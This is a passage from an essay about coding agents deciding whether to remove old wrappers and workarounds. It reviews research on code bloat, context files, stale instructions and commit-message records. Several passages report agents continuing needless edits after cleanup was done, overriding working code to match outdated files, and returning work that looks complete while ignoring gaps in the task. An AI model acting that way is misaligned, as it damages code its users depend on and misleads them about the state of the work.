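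*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under conditions close to these. Agents built a program and then extended it through several rounds of new requirements, with 196 rounds across 36 problems. In each round they received their own earlier code but not the earlier conversation. Verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs. Complexity became more concentrated in already complex functions in 77%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python repositories, and the average cost of a round more than doubled between the first and the last. Prompts that asked for better code made the code cleaner at the start but did not slow its decline.

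The results are consistent with the thicket, but they don't establish what causes it. Code also bloats when an agent adds new logic to the nearest function without much regard for the existing code. The researchers did not run the same agents with the earlier conversations restored, which would have shown how much of the decline came from forgetting.

Once such code gets into a project, it tends to stay. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed the lines that 2,794 merged changes added to 215 open-source projects, and found that programmers did not modify agents' code any sooner than people's. The code may have been good, or programmers may not have wanted to touch it. Reviewers may not filter out redundant code either. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote more of it than human developers did, but that reviewers reacted less negatively to the agents'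 code.

However, free removal does little to solve the problem of forgetting. An agent that cannot distinguish yesterday's accident from a fix made after last year's outage will make mistakes whether it tends to keep code or delete it. In this example, the difference is that the text field has never reached a user. Code that exists only on an unreleased branch cannot be a response to a failure in production, though it may fix one that the developer hit while testing. An agent can check the version history to see whether the code was released, and it can probably still ask the person who requested the feature. A sensible policy would let agents delete their own unreleased leftovers readily but require much more caution with anything that has been in service.

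### What clutter costs an agent

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) summarises research showing that models retrieve information worst from the middle of a long input and that their output gets worse as the input gets longer. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy can drop by up to 23% when only a tenth of the text is irrelevant. On this view, every dead layer slightly worsens an agent's work on the code around it. Dead layers may also raise costs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 agent-written changes, reports an association between code quality and how much agents spend on reviewing and fixing the code.

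For most wrappers the effect must be small. A twenty-line wrapper takes up perhaps 200 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text, in a window of 200,000. Three hundred of them would fill nearly a third of the window, but an agent opens only the files it thinks it needs. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering* reports that in repositories containing a lot of data, fewer than 2% of the files accounted for over 80% of the tokens. Those files were things like datasets and logs, which a team can hide from the agent without deleting any code. A good wrapper also saves text, because each caller can use one function instead of repeating the retries and checks.

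The more serious problem is that old code may mislead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *DCE-LLM* that dead code can confuse language models, and they trained a tool to find it that scored over 94% on a measure combining missed cases with false alarms. They define dead code as code that nothing uses or that can never run. But a layer that is no longer needed is usually still used and still runs. If Flink stopped leaking class loaders, for example, Beam would still clear Jackson's cache at every shutdown, and a tool like this would have no reason to flag the call.

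### When an agent does the checking

The most practical argument for removal is that agents have made it much faster. In *Deleting 400 stale i18n keys and the Bootstrap we'd carried for years*, a developer at the software-testing company mabl describes clearing out about 400 translation keys, the labels a program uses to look up its text in each language. They had piled up over years, and nobody dared touch them because nobody knew what still referred to them. An agent could check every reference in seconds, so a job the developer had always put off took an afternoon. Two colleagues also removed Bootstrap, a framework for styling web pages that the company had wanted to drop for years. The developer writes that other work always used to take priority over clean-ups like these, but the team now does them.

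It is unclear from the account what broke, if anything, but the argument is sound for this sort of material. A translation key serves no purpose if nothing looks it up. The main risk is that a program assembles the key while running, say by joining `"error."` to a number, so a search for the full name finds nothing. Removing a visual framework is a bigger job, but people can see on the screen whether it went wrong.

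A wrapper written after a failure is different, because a reference check can show that code calls it but not why it behaves as it does. For Beam's cache call, the check would find the line in `close()` and report that the method is in use. An agent that wanted to delete it would still not know whether any installation needed it. Reference checks are therefore decisive mainly in one direction: if nothing can reach a layer, it protects nobody, and a team can delete it without learning its history. (Power Peg would not have qualified, since a flag could still reach it.)

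Logging code better shows how well agents judge what to remove when the code is still in use. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 387 cases in which developers had removed or replaced logging statements, which record what a program is doing. They gave agents the source file and the aim of the change, but didn't say which statements to remove. Nearly all the results were valid code, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed the same logging as the developers and left everything else alone. In at least half of its tasks, each agent removed logging that the developers had kept.

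That is a strict standard, and the researchers accept that a different choice could have been equally good. It was also hard to guess a developer's wishes from one file. The agents came closer when they could read the commit message and discussion that accompanied the real change, which explained its purpose. An agent removing wrappers can therefore carry out the removal flawlessly and still have picked the wrong lines.

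The agent may also keep editing after the useful cleanup is done. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports an experiment in which users repeatedly asked five models to refactor 60 codebases. All five kept editing after there was nothing left to improve, and they often reversed a decision to stop when the user asked again. A standing instruction to clean up would give such an agent a reason to delete something every time it ran, and once the dead layers were gone, it would start deleting live ones.

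Supporters of removal can answer that version control makes mistakes easy to undo, since a team can delete the layer and restore it if anybody complains. This works well when the complaint comes quickly and is easy to trace to the change. A broken translation shows up as soon as someone opens the page. The class-loader leak would have taken days of restarts to show, and then it would have looked like a shortage of memory. Another mabl post, *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code*, describes the same difficulty for the person on call, who "owns" the code but lacks the understanding needed to debug it. Its author now asks, before shipping a change, whether they can explain why it is correct.

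### Looking up who wrote a layer

If machine-written layers deserve less deference, an agent needs to know which ones they are. Git shows who last changed each line and when, and many agents sign their commits. A team can use this to adjust its estimate of the chance that a layer is live. In the earlier example, removal becomes the better choice once that chance falls below 4%, so learning that an agent added a retry unasked could be enough to justify removing it.

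A signature helps identify an agent's commit, but a missing signature is little evidence that a person wrote it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that signatures are optional. For example, Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them switch it off. The researchers then tried to recognise agents' commits without signatures, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. When agents' commits made up about 6% of the total, the rate at which signed ones actually occurred, at most a third of the commits flagged by the best detector came from an agent. A team that used this detector to choose which layers to delete would mostly delete people's work.

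Changes signed by an agent can also contain code written by people. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged changes that a dataset attributed to agents and found that people had also made substantial edits in 21.8% of them and had written all the substantial code in another 6.2%.

If a layer dates from before mid-2021, when GitHub first previewed its Copilot assistant, a person almost certainly wrote it, and Chesterton's premise that it was built for a reason holds. To date a layer, the agent has to trace its lines to their origin, because reformatting or moving code gives it a newer date. But an older layer is also, other things being equal, less likely to still be needed, because the problem it solved has had more time to disappear.

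Even a reliable label would not tell a reader why the code was written, which is the most useful fact. A user may have told the agent that the server drops connections every night and asked for a retry, which is as good a reason for a wrapper as any other. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracybot* that the prompt shows why code was written, while a label saying it is AI-generated does not. Their tool links each line that an agent wrote to the conversation that produced it, and others, such as Git AI and Cursor Blame, link lines to a whole session. With a record like that, a reader could see whether the user had mentioned a failure or had only asked for a value from Redis, with the agent adding the retries on its own. In the second case, there is little reason to treat the wrapper as stored knowledge, and a team can judge it on whether retries are worth having.

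## The case for writing the reasons down

On the third view, neither keeping nor deleting an unexplained layer is a safe default, because whoever decides does not know what the layer is for. The remedy is for someone who knows to record the reason where the next reader will see it.

In the earlier calculation, a written reason lowers C, the cost of finding out whether a layer is live. The reason is easiest to write down on the day someone adds the layer, when they have just spent hours or days on the failure. Suppose a note costs 20 to write and saves a later reader an inquiry that would cost 500. The note is worth writing if there is more than a 4% chance that anyone will need to ask.

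A missing reason causes more problems when an agent does the work. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) uses "intent gap" to mean the difference between what a team wants and what it has written down. A developer given a thin description of a task could ask a colleague, but an agent may invent or ignore whatever the description leaves open and still return something that looks complete.

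Where the reasons are written down also matters. The tianpan.co blog post *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* argues, from experience and without data, that agents seldom read the version history unless someone asks them to, and that the history often records only what changed. Its example is a commit that removes an "unused" safeguard against charging customers twice. The team had built the safeguard after an incident that affected 4,200 customers, but the explanation was in chat messages and a report outside the repository.

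### What each kind of record can hold

An agent that reads a line of code will usually see the comment directly above it. Developers can use that comment to record the condition that caused the failure, the effect, an issue number for the details, and when somebody may delete the wrapper or workaround. But nothing forces anyone to obey a comment or keep it up to date.

A characterisation test, a term Michael Feathers popularised in his 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, records what code does now, whether or not that is what it should do. To write one, a programmer calls the code with an expected result that is sure to be wrong, reads the real result in the failure message, and changes the test to expect that. The programmer does not need to know why the code behaves as it does. For the `fetch_orders` wrapper, such tests might record that it retries after a dropped connection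 and returns orders sorted by date. An agent that replaced the wrapper with a direct call would then see a test fail before the monthly report went wrong. However, the tests don't show whether the retries matter more than the sorting, and they will keep passing long after the service has stopped dropping connections, so they also need a sentence of explanation.

A team can record a choice that affects many files, such as a rule that all payments go through one in-house client, in an architecture decision record, a short document that gives the context, the decision and its consequences. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, credits Michael Nygard with popularising the format in 2011, but points out that it does not cover small decisions such as how one module retries. These small decisions are far more numerous, and teams lose them most often.

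Many bypasses happen because an agent never opens the wrapper, so it never sees the comments inside. The harness loads a context file such as AGENTS.md at the start of every session, so a team can put the rule and its reason there, for example "Fetch orders only through `fetch_orders`, because the service drops connections." A team should include only the few wrappers that new code is likely to miss, because the whole file is loaded each time.

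### Beam's cache call, annotated

A better comment than Beam's would stand at the call itself, where an agent reading a slice of the file would see it:

```java
} finally {
  // Prevents a memory leak when Flink restarts a job (BEAM-6460).
  // Condition: the job uses Flink's copy of Jackson, as with
  //   parent-first class loading or some YARN set-ups.
  // Effect: Jackson's cache keeps the old job's classes in memory, so
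  //   every restart adds a copy until the worker process dies.
  // New functions and sources need this call when they close, too.
  // Remove when: class memory stays flat over 50 restarts without this
  //   call, on every kind of Flink installation that Beam supports.
  FlinkClassloading.deleteStaticCaches();
}
```

The comment uses eight lines to explain one line of code, but its last two lines turn an open-ended investigation into a defined experiment. Harper ran the same experiment at one restart a minute. At that rate, fifty restarts would take less than an hour on each kind of installation.

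The test can be much faster, because it only has to check that closing a function lets go of the old classes:

```java
@Test
public void closeReleasesClassesOfFinishedJob() throws Exception {
  // BEAM-6460: must fail if close() stops clearing Jackson's cache.
  RichFunction function = openTestFunction();
  WeakReference<ClassLoader> oldJob = cacheTypeFromOldJob();

  function.close();

  for (int i = 0; i < 50 && oldJob.get() != null; i++) {
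    System.gc();
    Thread.sleep(100);
  }
  assertNull("Jackson still holds the old job's classes", oldJob.get());
}

private static WeakReference<ClassLoader> cacheTypeFromOldJob()
    throws Exception {
  URL code = JobOptions.class.getProtectionDomain()
      .getCodeSource().getLocation();
  try (URLClassLoader loader =
      new URLClassLoader(new URL[] {code}, null)) {
    Class<?> copy = loader.loadClass(JobOptions.class.getName());
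    TypeFactory.defaultInstance().constructType(copy);
    return new WeakReference<>(loader);
  }
}
```

Here `JobOptions` is an empty class in the test file, and `openTestFunction()` stands for the set-up code that opens a Beam function that does nothing. The second method simulates an earlier run of the job by loading a separate copy of `JobOptions` through a temporary class loader and making Jackson cache that copy. The test uses a weak reference to check whether Java has discarded the loader, because a normal reference would keep the loader alive. Java is not guaranteed to free memory on request, so the test makes the request up to fifty times before it fails. Whoever adds the test should temporarily delete the cache call and confirm that the test fails, since a test that passes either way would not show whether the call works.

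This would catch an agent that simplified `close()`, but it cannot show whether a Flink installation still needs the call. It also doesn't cover a new source with its own `close()` method. To cover that case, Beam would need another line in a context file or a test of every function and source.

### Lore: reasons in the commit message

In March 2026, Stetsenko proposed Lore, a way to keep the reasons for code changes in the version history. A commit stores the change but drops most of the reasoning behind it, including the constraints, the options the author rejected and the weaknesses they knew about. Stetsenko calls this lost reasoning the "decision shadow".

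Under Lore, the author of a commit gives the reason for the change in the first line of the message and the background in a short text after it. Up to nine optional fields follow, written as trailers, `Key: value` lines that Git already supports. The paper's example is an in-house layer that someone might want to tidy up. A login service returns inconsistent error codes when a user's session token expires, so the team's code treats every error code from 400 to 499 as a possible expiry and refreshes the token.

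| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `Constraint` | A rule that shaped the decision and may still apply | The login service offers no way to inspect a token |
| `Rejected` | An alternative, and why the author dismissed it | Refreshing on a timer, because of a race condition |
| `Confidence` | Low, medium or high | High |
| `Scope-risk` | How widely the change could do damage | Narrow |
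| `Reversibility` | Whether undoing it is clean, needs a migration or is impossible | Clean |
| `Directive` | An instruction to whoever changes the code next | Do not narrow the error handling without checking the service |
| `Tested` | What the author checked | Refreshing one expired token |
| `Not-tested` | What the author did not check | A slow start of the login service |
| `Related` | Other commits that belong with this one | (not used) |

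An agent discovers Lore from a configuration file or from the commit messages, and runs `lore --help` to learn the commands. Before editing a file, it runs `lore context` with the file's path to load the decisions recorded about it. Another command, `lore stale`, lists constraints that may be out of date. When the agent finishes, it writes its own commit in the same format. For Beam's cache call, the `Rejected` field could have recorded that waiting for Flink to fix the leak would leave other users unprotected.

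Stetsenko has not tested Lore but suggests a trial in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages. The trial would compare how often agents succeed, how long they take, how often they propose something the team has already rejected, and how many rounds of review each change needs. With only one team on each side, it could not separate the effect of Lore from differences between the teams.

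Stetsenko also argues that a Lore record cannot get out of sync with the code, since nobody can alter a commit once it is part of the history. This ties the record to the change it describes, but a constraint is often a claim about something outside the repository. If the login service adds a way to inspect tokens, the old message that there isn't one will be false, and someone will have to correct it in a later commit. Lore also depends on the agent running a command before it edits, which a team would probably have to ask for in its context file.

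### Do context files help agents?

Most researchers who have tested context files more directly have found little effect on whether agents solve their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen Code with a small open model. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real GitHub issues, and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written context files. Model-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the standard tasks and 2% on the new ones, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

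Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with 17 tasks and 288 runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would fail to detect even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time.

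Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, did find a benefit, which they attribute to how they wrote the guidance. They had a model invent bugs in a repository, try to fix them using the current guidance, and revise the guidance wherever the attempt fell short. A small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then solved 33.0% of a standard set of tasks, versus 28.3% with the unrefined guidance and 25.5% with none. It produced usable patches more often, but those patches were no more likely to be correct. They also limited the model to a short context window, so a stronger agent with a longer one might gain less.

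The studies differ on cost. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23%, and files written by developers raised it by up to 19%, because agents ran more tests and read more of the repository. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Codex 124 small changes to reproduce. The median run took 28.6% less time with the file and produced 16.6% less output, but they did not check whether the results were correct. Their tasks were also limited to 100 changed lines, and knowing where to look may save an agent more on tasks of that size.

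These results do not settle whether a team should write down why its wrappers exist. The files in these experiments mostly contained general guidance, such as overviews, style rules and test commands, much of which an agent can work out from the code. Khatri examined the runs that nearly succeeded and found that they failed for lack of skill, not for lack of a fact the file could have supplied. He leaves open whether a fact the agent cannot infer would help, and the reason for a wrapper is often such a fact. The scoring also suits this question poorly, because the kind of tests these studies used would still pass if Beam's cache call were removed.

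One of Khatri's results bears more directly on the question because it concerns a fact that somebody had learned by running the code. One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. Claude ran the whole suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a handful of tasks that Khatri picked out afterwards.

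The evidence that agents follow specific written instructions is much stronger. In Gloaguen and colleagues' runs, agents used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a feature that could be written in two equally correct ways, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. When all the existing code did it one way, agents copied that in 359 of 360 runs, even though they otherwise tended to choose the other way. The researchers then asked for the opposite of what the code did. Without guidance, agents complied in none of 60 runs. They complied in 38 when given a code example, and in 59 when given a written rule that said it took priority over the existing code.

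This suggests that agents will tend to copy how neighbouring code uses a wrapper, and that a written rule can correct them when that code is a bad example. Agents followed the example of three files in 347 of 360 runs when the files belonged to the feature they were extending, but in only 13 when the files were in a different part of the project. A team therefore has more need of a written rule if its wrapper appears only in distant code. But Zhu and colleagues tested instructions that gave no reasons, on choices where nothing would break. A reason should matter most when an agent has to decide whether the rule still applies.

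### When the record is out of date

If agents follow what a team writes, they will also follow it after it becomes false. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises work by Treude and Baltes, who ran an automatic checker on the context files of 356 repositories and found references to code that no longer existed in 23% of them.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the code used another. Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed. A team that forgets to update its notes could therefore lose a wrapper or workaround it still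 uses.

As a remedy, the researchers also added a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation and asked the agent to report any conflict. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and stopped rewriting it. This instruction should protect most layers, since they are existing code. In a project where most of the code already bypasses the wrapper, though, the agent would copy the bypass. The instruction also cannot help with a claim that the code does not contradict, such as a comment about how Flink behaves.

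Agents rarely correct a wrong record on their own. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from real projects and had two Claude models fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, and in 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Nearly every run still fixed the bug. Agents did not edit the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would have found the same wrong line. Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. Without the line about where to add a component, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs.

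An outdated reason for a layer produces no error, as a moved folder would, so an agent that believes it will keep a layer that is no longer needed. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) found signs of outdated reasons among the rules and checks he had added to his own repository after agents made mistakes. He replayed five old failures with and without their fixes. Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one repository and three runs per condition, but it supports his advice to re-test such rules occasionally and remove the obsolete ones. With a removal condition like the one in the Beam comment, people know what to re-test.

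Automatic checks can find some outdated records. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that compares a project's documentation with its code and with outside facts, such as the features of a library it depends on. On 6,000 commits it found 244 real errors, and 75% of its alerts were correct, at less than a cent per commit. It covers README files and guides but not comments in the code. It looks only for errors that a commit introduces, so a fix in Flink would not trigger it until Beam changed something, for example by upgrading to the new version. No tool of this kind can check how Beam's users have set up their clusters.

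### What authors leave out, and what agents overlook

Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge is an objection to writing reasons down at all, but it is weaker for wrappers and workarounds written after a failure, because people can usually state the reason for those. An author may also leave out a fact that seems too obvious to mention, such as that every server runs in one data centre. Where nobody can explain the behaviour, a characterisation test can still record it.

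The more ordinary problem is that people don't get round to writing the reasons down. Tacheny and colleagues propose a rule that no change is finished until the team has updated its shared knowledge base, which includes the reasons for decisions. About ten people at one company have tried the method on 19 changes, and an experiment with students is planned. Stetsenko would have agents write the reasons, since they have the context of a change while making it, and people would only review the result. But reviewers may approve the text without checking it. If an agent added a retry on its own initiative and invented a plausible reason for it, later readers could mistake that reason for something the team had learned. Each record should therefore include the source of its reason, such as an incident, a user's request or the agent's own guess.

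Finally, every instruction competes with the others for the model's attention. Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which context files more than tripled in length over their lifetime. The evidence that longer files are harmful is mixed. An experiment with 1,650 sessions, which he also cites, found no significant effect of a file's length on how well agents obeyed it, but *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports a finding that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on. An agent may therefore follow a rule it read at the start less closely by the time it reaches `close()`. If the rule is in a comment at that line, the agent reads it when it is needed, and it takes up no context in sessions that never open the file.

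## How often workarounds guard against problems that still exist

People who would keep unexplained layers and people who would delete them disagree first about how likely a layer is to guard against a problem that still exists. In the earlier cost example, deleting a layer without investigating it made sense only if that chance was below 4%. No repository study measures the chance directly, but counts of workarounds in public projects show what kinds of problem lie behind them, how often an upstream project fixes the fault, and how long a workaround stays after the fix.

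### Where the problems come from

Yan and colleagues searched the Apache foundation's issue tracker for closed bug reports with the resolution "Workaround" and found 221. They dropped 21 because somebody had already fixed the problem by the time the report came in, which left 200 workarounds from 81 projects. They read each report and its discussion, and the code change if they could find one, to learn why the programmers had worked around the bug instead of fixing it. A few workarounds have more than one cause, so the shares add up to 102%.

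| Where the problem lay | Share | Example | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library the project uses | 24% | A new release of a testing library broke Thrift's build | A fix in every version of the library that the project supports |
| A program that uses the project | 16% | The logging library Log4j crashed when IBM's WebSphere server called it, because of a bug in WebSphere | Users of that program upgrading it |
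| The programming environment | 23.5% | A Linux file service made a test of the cluster manager Mesos fail | A change on every machine that runs the software |
| The project itself | 38.5% | OpenJPA, a database library, stores one type of number in the wrong format, and correcting this could break existing applications | The project deciding to pay for a real fix |

The last column is an inference from the causes. Yan and colleagues did not follow the workarounds over time, and they leave the question of whether programmers remove them after a fix to future work. Still, the causes suggest that many workarounds last a long time. In more than half the cases the problem lay outside the project, so the team could not fix it and might not hear when somebody else did. Some problems inside a project may never end either. More than half of the problems inside projects (21.5% of all the workarounds)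 came from settings. For example, users of the data-processing engine Spark had to switch on event logging to see their applications through one of its interfaces, and anyone who wants that feature will always need the setting.

Programmers changed how their code and a library fit together in 41% of the 200 cases, for example by calling a different function or moving to another version. They changed their own project in 40.5%, mostly its settings (23.5%) or build files (11%). They changed the programming environment in 13.5% and repaired nothing in 8%. Only four of the workarounds were wrappers. The categories that plainly involve program code, such as changed calls, copied library code, wrappers and stopgap repairs, make up about a fifth of the sample, so the evidence about layers in code comes from only a few dozen cases. An agent that looks for workarounds only in functions will miss the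 many that consist of a version limit or a setting.

The harm from wrongly deleting a workaround depends partly on the symptoms of the problem it guards against. Build or test errors made up 21% of the problems. If a team deletes a workaround for one of these while the problem still exists, the next build will probably show it. Crashes (40.5%) and unexpected behaviour (33.5%) may take much longer to return.

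### Four ways around an upstream bug

*An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2017) covers bugs that start in one project and cause trouble in another. It uses 271 pairs of bug reports from scientific Python, a family of projects that depend heavily on a few core libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. Each pair has one report to the upstream project, where the fault was, and one to a downstream project it affected. In 60 pairs, the downstream developers had written a workaround.

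Nine of those 60 bugs had no upstream fix when the researchers checked, so 15% of the workarounds certainly still guarded against an existing bug. They compared the other 51 workarounds with the upstream fixes. Eight used the same approach as the fix, and in one of these Astropy, an astronomy library, had copied NumPy's fix. The other 43 used a different approach and were usually smaller, with a median of 26 changed lines against 36 for the fixes. An agent that reads the upstream fix will therefore seldom find matching code downstream, and has to work out that the two pieces of code deal with the same bug.

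The researchers found four patterns, which cover 37 of the 60 workarounds:

- Developers called a different function that does the same job (10 cases). ObsPy, a library for earthquake data, crashed on some systems when it created an array with NumPy's `np.array`, so its developers used `np.frombuffer` instead.
- They kept the faulty function for the cases it handled correctly, and used something else or raised an error in the rest (15 cases). SciPy, a library of scientific routines, did this with a NumPy function that failed when several threads called it at once.
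- They changed the input to a form the function could handle (9 cases). PyHRF, a package for analysing brain scans, converted 1-bit images to 8-bit ones because SciPy crashed on the originals.
- They corrected the output (3 cases). After a new version of Pandas, a library for tables of data, began turning some dates into integers, a project called Clair turned them back into dates.

These workarounds differ a good deal in how easily a later reader could recognise them. ObsPy's looks like an ordinary choice between two functions, and an agent might switch back to the more common one for consistency. Clair's conversion looks redundant to anyone whose version of Pandas returns dates correctly. SciPy's is the easiest to check, because its code contains the version number that determines whether the workaround is needed.

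### Why SciPy kept its workaround after NumPy's fix

The SciPy bug affected `fftconvolve`, a function that combines two signals. It gave trouble in programs with several threads, and the developers traced this to NumPy's routines for Fourier transforms of real (non-complex) numbers. NumPy fixed the routines. SciPy's developers added a workaround anyway, because SciPy also supported older NumPy versions without the fix. In simplified form, it works like this:

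```python
old_numpy = numpy_version < (1, 9)

if real_inputs and (not old_numpy or lock.acquire(blocking=False)):
    try:
        result = numpy_fft(a, b)    # fast
    finally:
        if old_numpy:
            lock.release()
else:
    result = scipy_fft(a, b)        # slower, but safe with threads
```

With NumPy versions older than 1.9, only one thread at a time can hold the lock and use the fast routine. Other threads that arrive while the lock is held use SciPy's slower routine. With NumPy 1.9 or later, the code skips the lock and every thread uses the fast routine.

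One developer had suggested the simpler workaround of adding a zero imaginary part to every input so that SciPy's own routine would always handle it. Others objected because NumPy's routine was much faster, and one did not want the workaround to hold back people who already had a fixed NumPy. The developers therefore chose the more complicated version deliberately. An agent that replaced it with the simpler one would still get correct results but would slow the function down for everyone.

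The example shows that a workaround can still be needed after an upstream fix. The lock does nothing for users with NumPy 1.9 but still prevents the fault for those with NumPy 1.8, so SciPy needs it until it stops supporting versions before 1.9. An agent can often look this up, since a Python package usually lists the oldest version of each library it accepts. If that version already contains the fix, the workaround is probably no longer needed.

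An in-house application usually has fewer versions to support than a public library, whose users run many different ones. A company that runs one version of NumPy on all its machines could delete such a branch as soon as it had upgraded. These studies of public libraries may therefore overstate how long a company's own workarounds remain necessary after an upstream fix.

### Whether a fix arrives, and who hears about it

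Workarounds are a normal response to upstream bugs. *How do Developers Fix Cross-project Correlated Bugs?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey in which 89.3% of downstream developers said they usually work around such a bug. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so this doesn't mean that developers work around nine bugs in ten. The survey had 116 responses from upstream and downstream developers together, a response rate of 17.2%. Workarounds were less common in the 271 pairs that the researchers read themselves. They counted the 60 workarounds, 8 cases in which developers restricted which upstream versions people could use, and 49 in which developers just waited for the fix.

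How long a workaround is needed depends partly on whether the upstream project fixes the bug. Saeidi, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *What About Our Bug?*, studied 500 of the most widely used packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries. They used language models to sort 30,340 bug reports, then calculated what share of the bugs that were each package's responsibility its maintainers had resolved. The median was 70%, and the middle half of packages ranged from 55% to 89%.

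This is less favourable than the 51 fixes out of 60 in scientific Python. The difference may come from how the researchers chose their bugs. Ding and colleagues included only bugs that somebody had traced to a specific upstream report, which probably made a fix more likely. A similar effect appears within the npm study. Saeidi and colleagues classified 1,729 reports by hand and counted only 87 bugs that maintainers had left unresolved, but every report in that set was closed and labelled "bug", so somebody had already dealt with it in some way.

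Some of those 87 bugs were left unresolved because they affected only rare cases, raised objections about design, or came from a package's own dependencies. Others were in packages that were no longer actively maintained. If maintainers have decided not to fix a bug, a downstream team can expect to need its workaround for as long as it uses the package.

Teams seem to write fewer workarounds when a fixed version is available. In *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories*, Nakano, Yin and colleagues (2020) read 250 reports that cited a publicly listed security flaw. Projects handled 88 of them by moving to a fixed version of a dependency. They changed their own code in 32, but 17 of those involved flaws in that code, so at most 15 were workarounds for someone else's flaw, which the researchers call "wrapping". A workaround may therefore be a sign that its author had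 no usable fix at the time, but it is weak evidence of whether one has been released since.

When a fix does arrive, downstream developers may not find out. In Ma and colleagues' survey, 69.1% of respondents thought that affected projects needed to be notified of upstream fixes so they could remove outdated workarounds, but upstream developers saw this as an extra burden. They also often would not know whom to notify. Zhong points out in *Understanding Compiler Bugs in Real Development* (2025) that compiler bug reports seldom list the projects a bug has affected and do not describe how programmers worked around it.

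Researchers have to search downstream projects to find such workarounds. *From Bug Reports to Workarounds* (He and Zhong, 2025) collected 806 commits whose messages mentioned bugs in the gcc and llvm compilers, from 632 GitHub projects. It examined 219 of these commits closely and found that programmers often got around the bugs by changing their programs or build files. The build file changes often created technical debt, which the projects ought to clear once the compiler is fixed. For instance, a build file that turns off an optimisation can keep slowing a program down long after the workaround is no longer needed.

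### Workarounds that outlast the fault

Some programmers note in a comment when a workaround can be removed. Researchers use the term self-admitted technical debt for code that its programmer has described in a comment as temporary or inadequate. The debt is "on hold" if the programmer writes that the code is waiting for an outside event, such as the closing of an issue. A comment in Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, labels some code as a workaround "to remove after HADOOP-11938".

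Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, searched the histories of ten Java projects and found 1,530 comments that cited an issue. Only 133 were on hold, meaning that they described code waiting for some event. Developers had already removed 93 of those, leaving 40 in the code. The rest of the 1,530 cited the issue for information, usually to explain the code. Beam's comment on its cache call would belong with these, because it gives an issue number but no event to wait for.

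Ten of those 40 on-hold comments, a quarter, were out of date at that point because somebody had already closed the issue they were waiting for as fixed. The other 30 were apparently still waiting. Developers had already removed four of the ten by the time the researchers came to report them.

The removed comments show how quickly developers reacted:

| When developers removed the comment | Comments |
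|---|---|
| Before the issue was resolved | 54 |
| After the issue was resolved | 30 |
| While the issue was still open, or after a decision not to fix it | 9 |

More than half of the 93 were removed before the issue they depended on was resolved. Some of these removals may have been part of the fix, since programmers often commit a change shortly before closing the related issue. Of the 30 removed afterwards, about 53% were removed on the day the issue was resolved, but 13% stayed for more than a year.

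These percentages overstate how promptly developers removed comments, because they leave out the comments that nobody had yet removed. Forty comments were still in place when their issue was resolved. Developers later removed 30 of them, about 16 on the same day, and the other ten were still there, out of date. So about 24 of the 40 (60%) stayed for at least a day after the issue was resolved, though the sample is so small that a few different cases would change the result noticeably.

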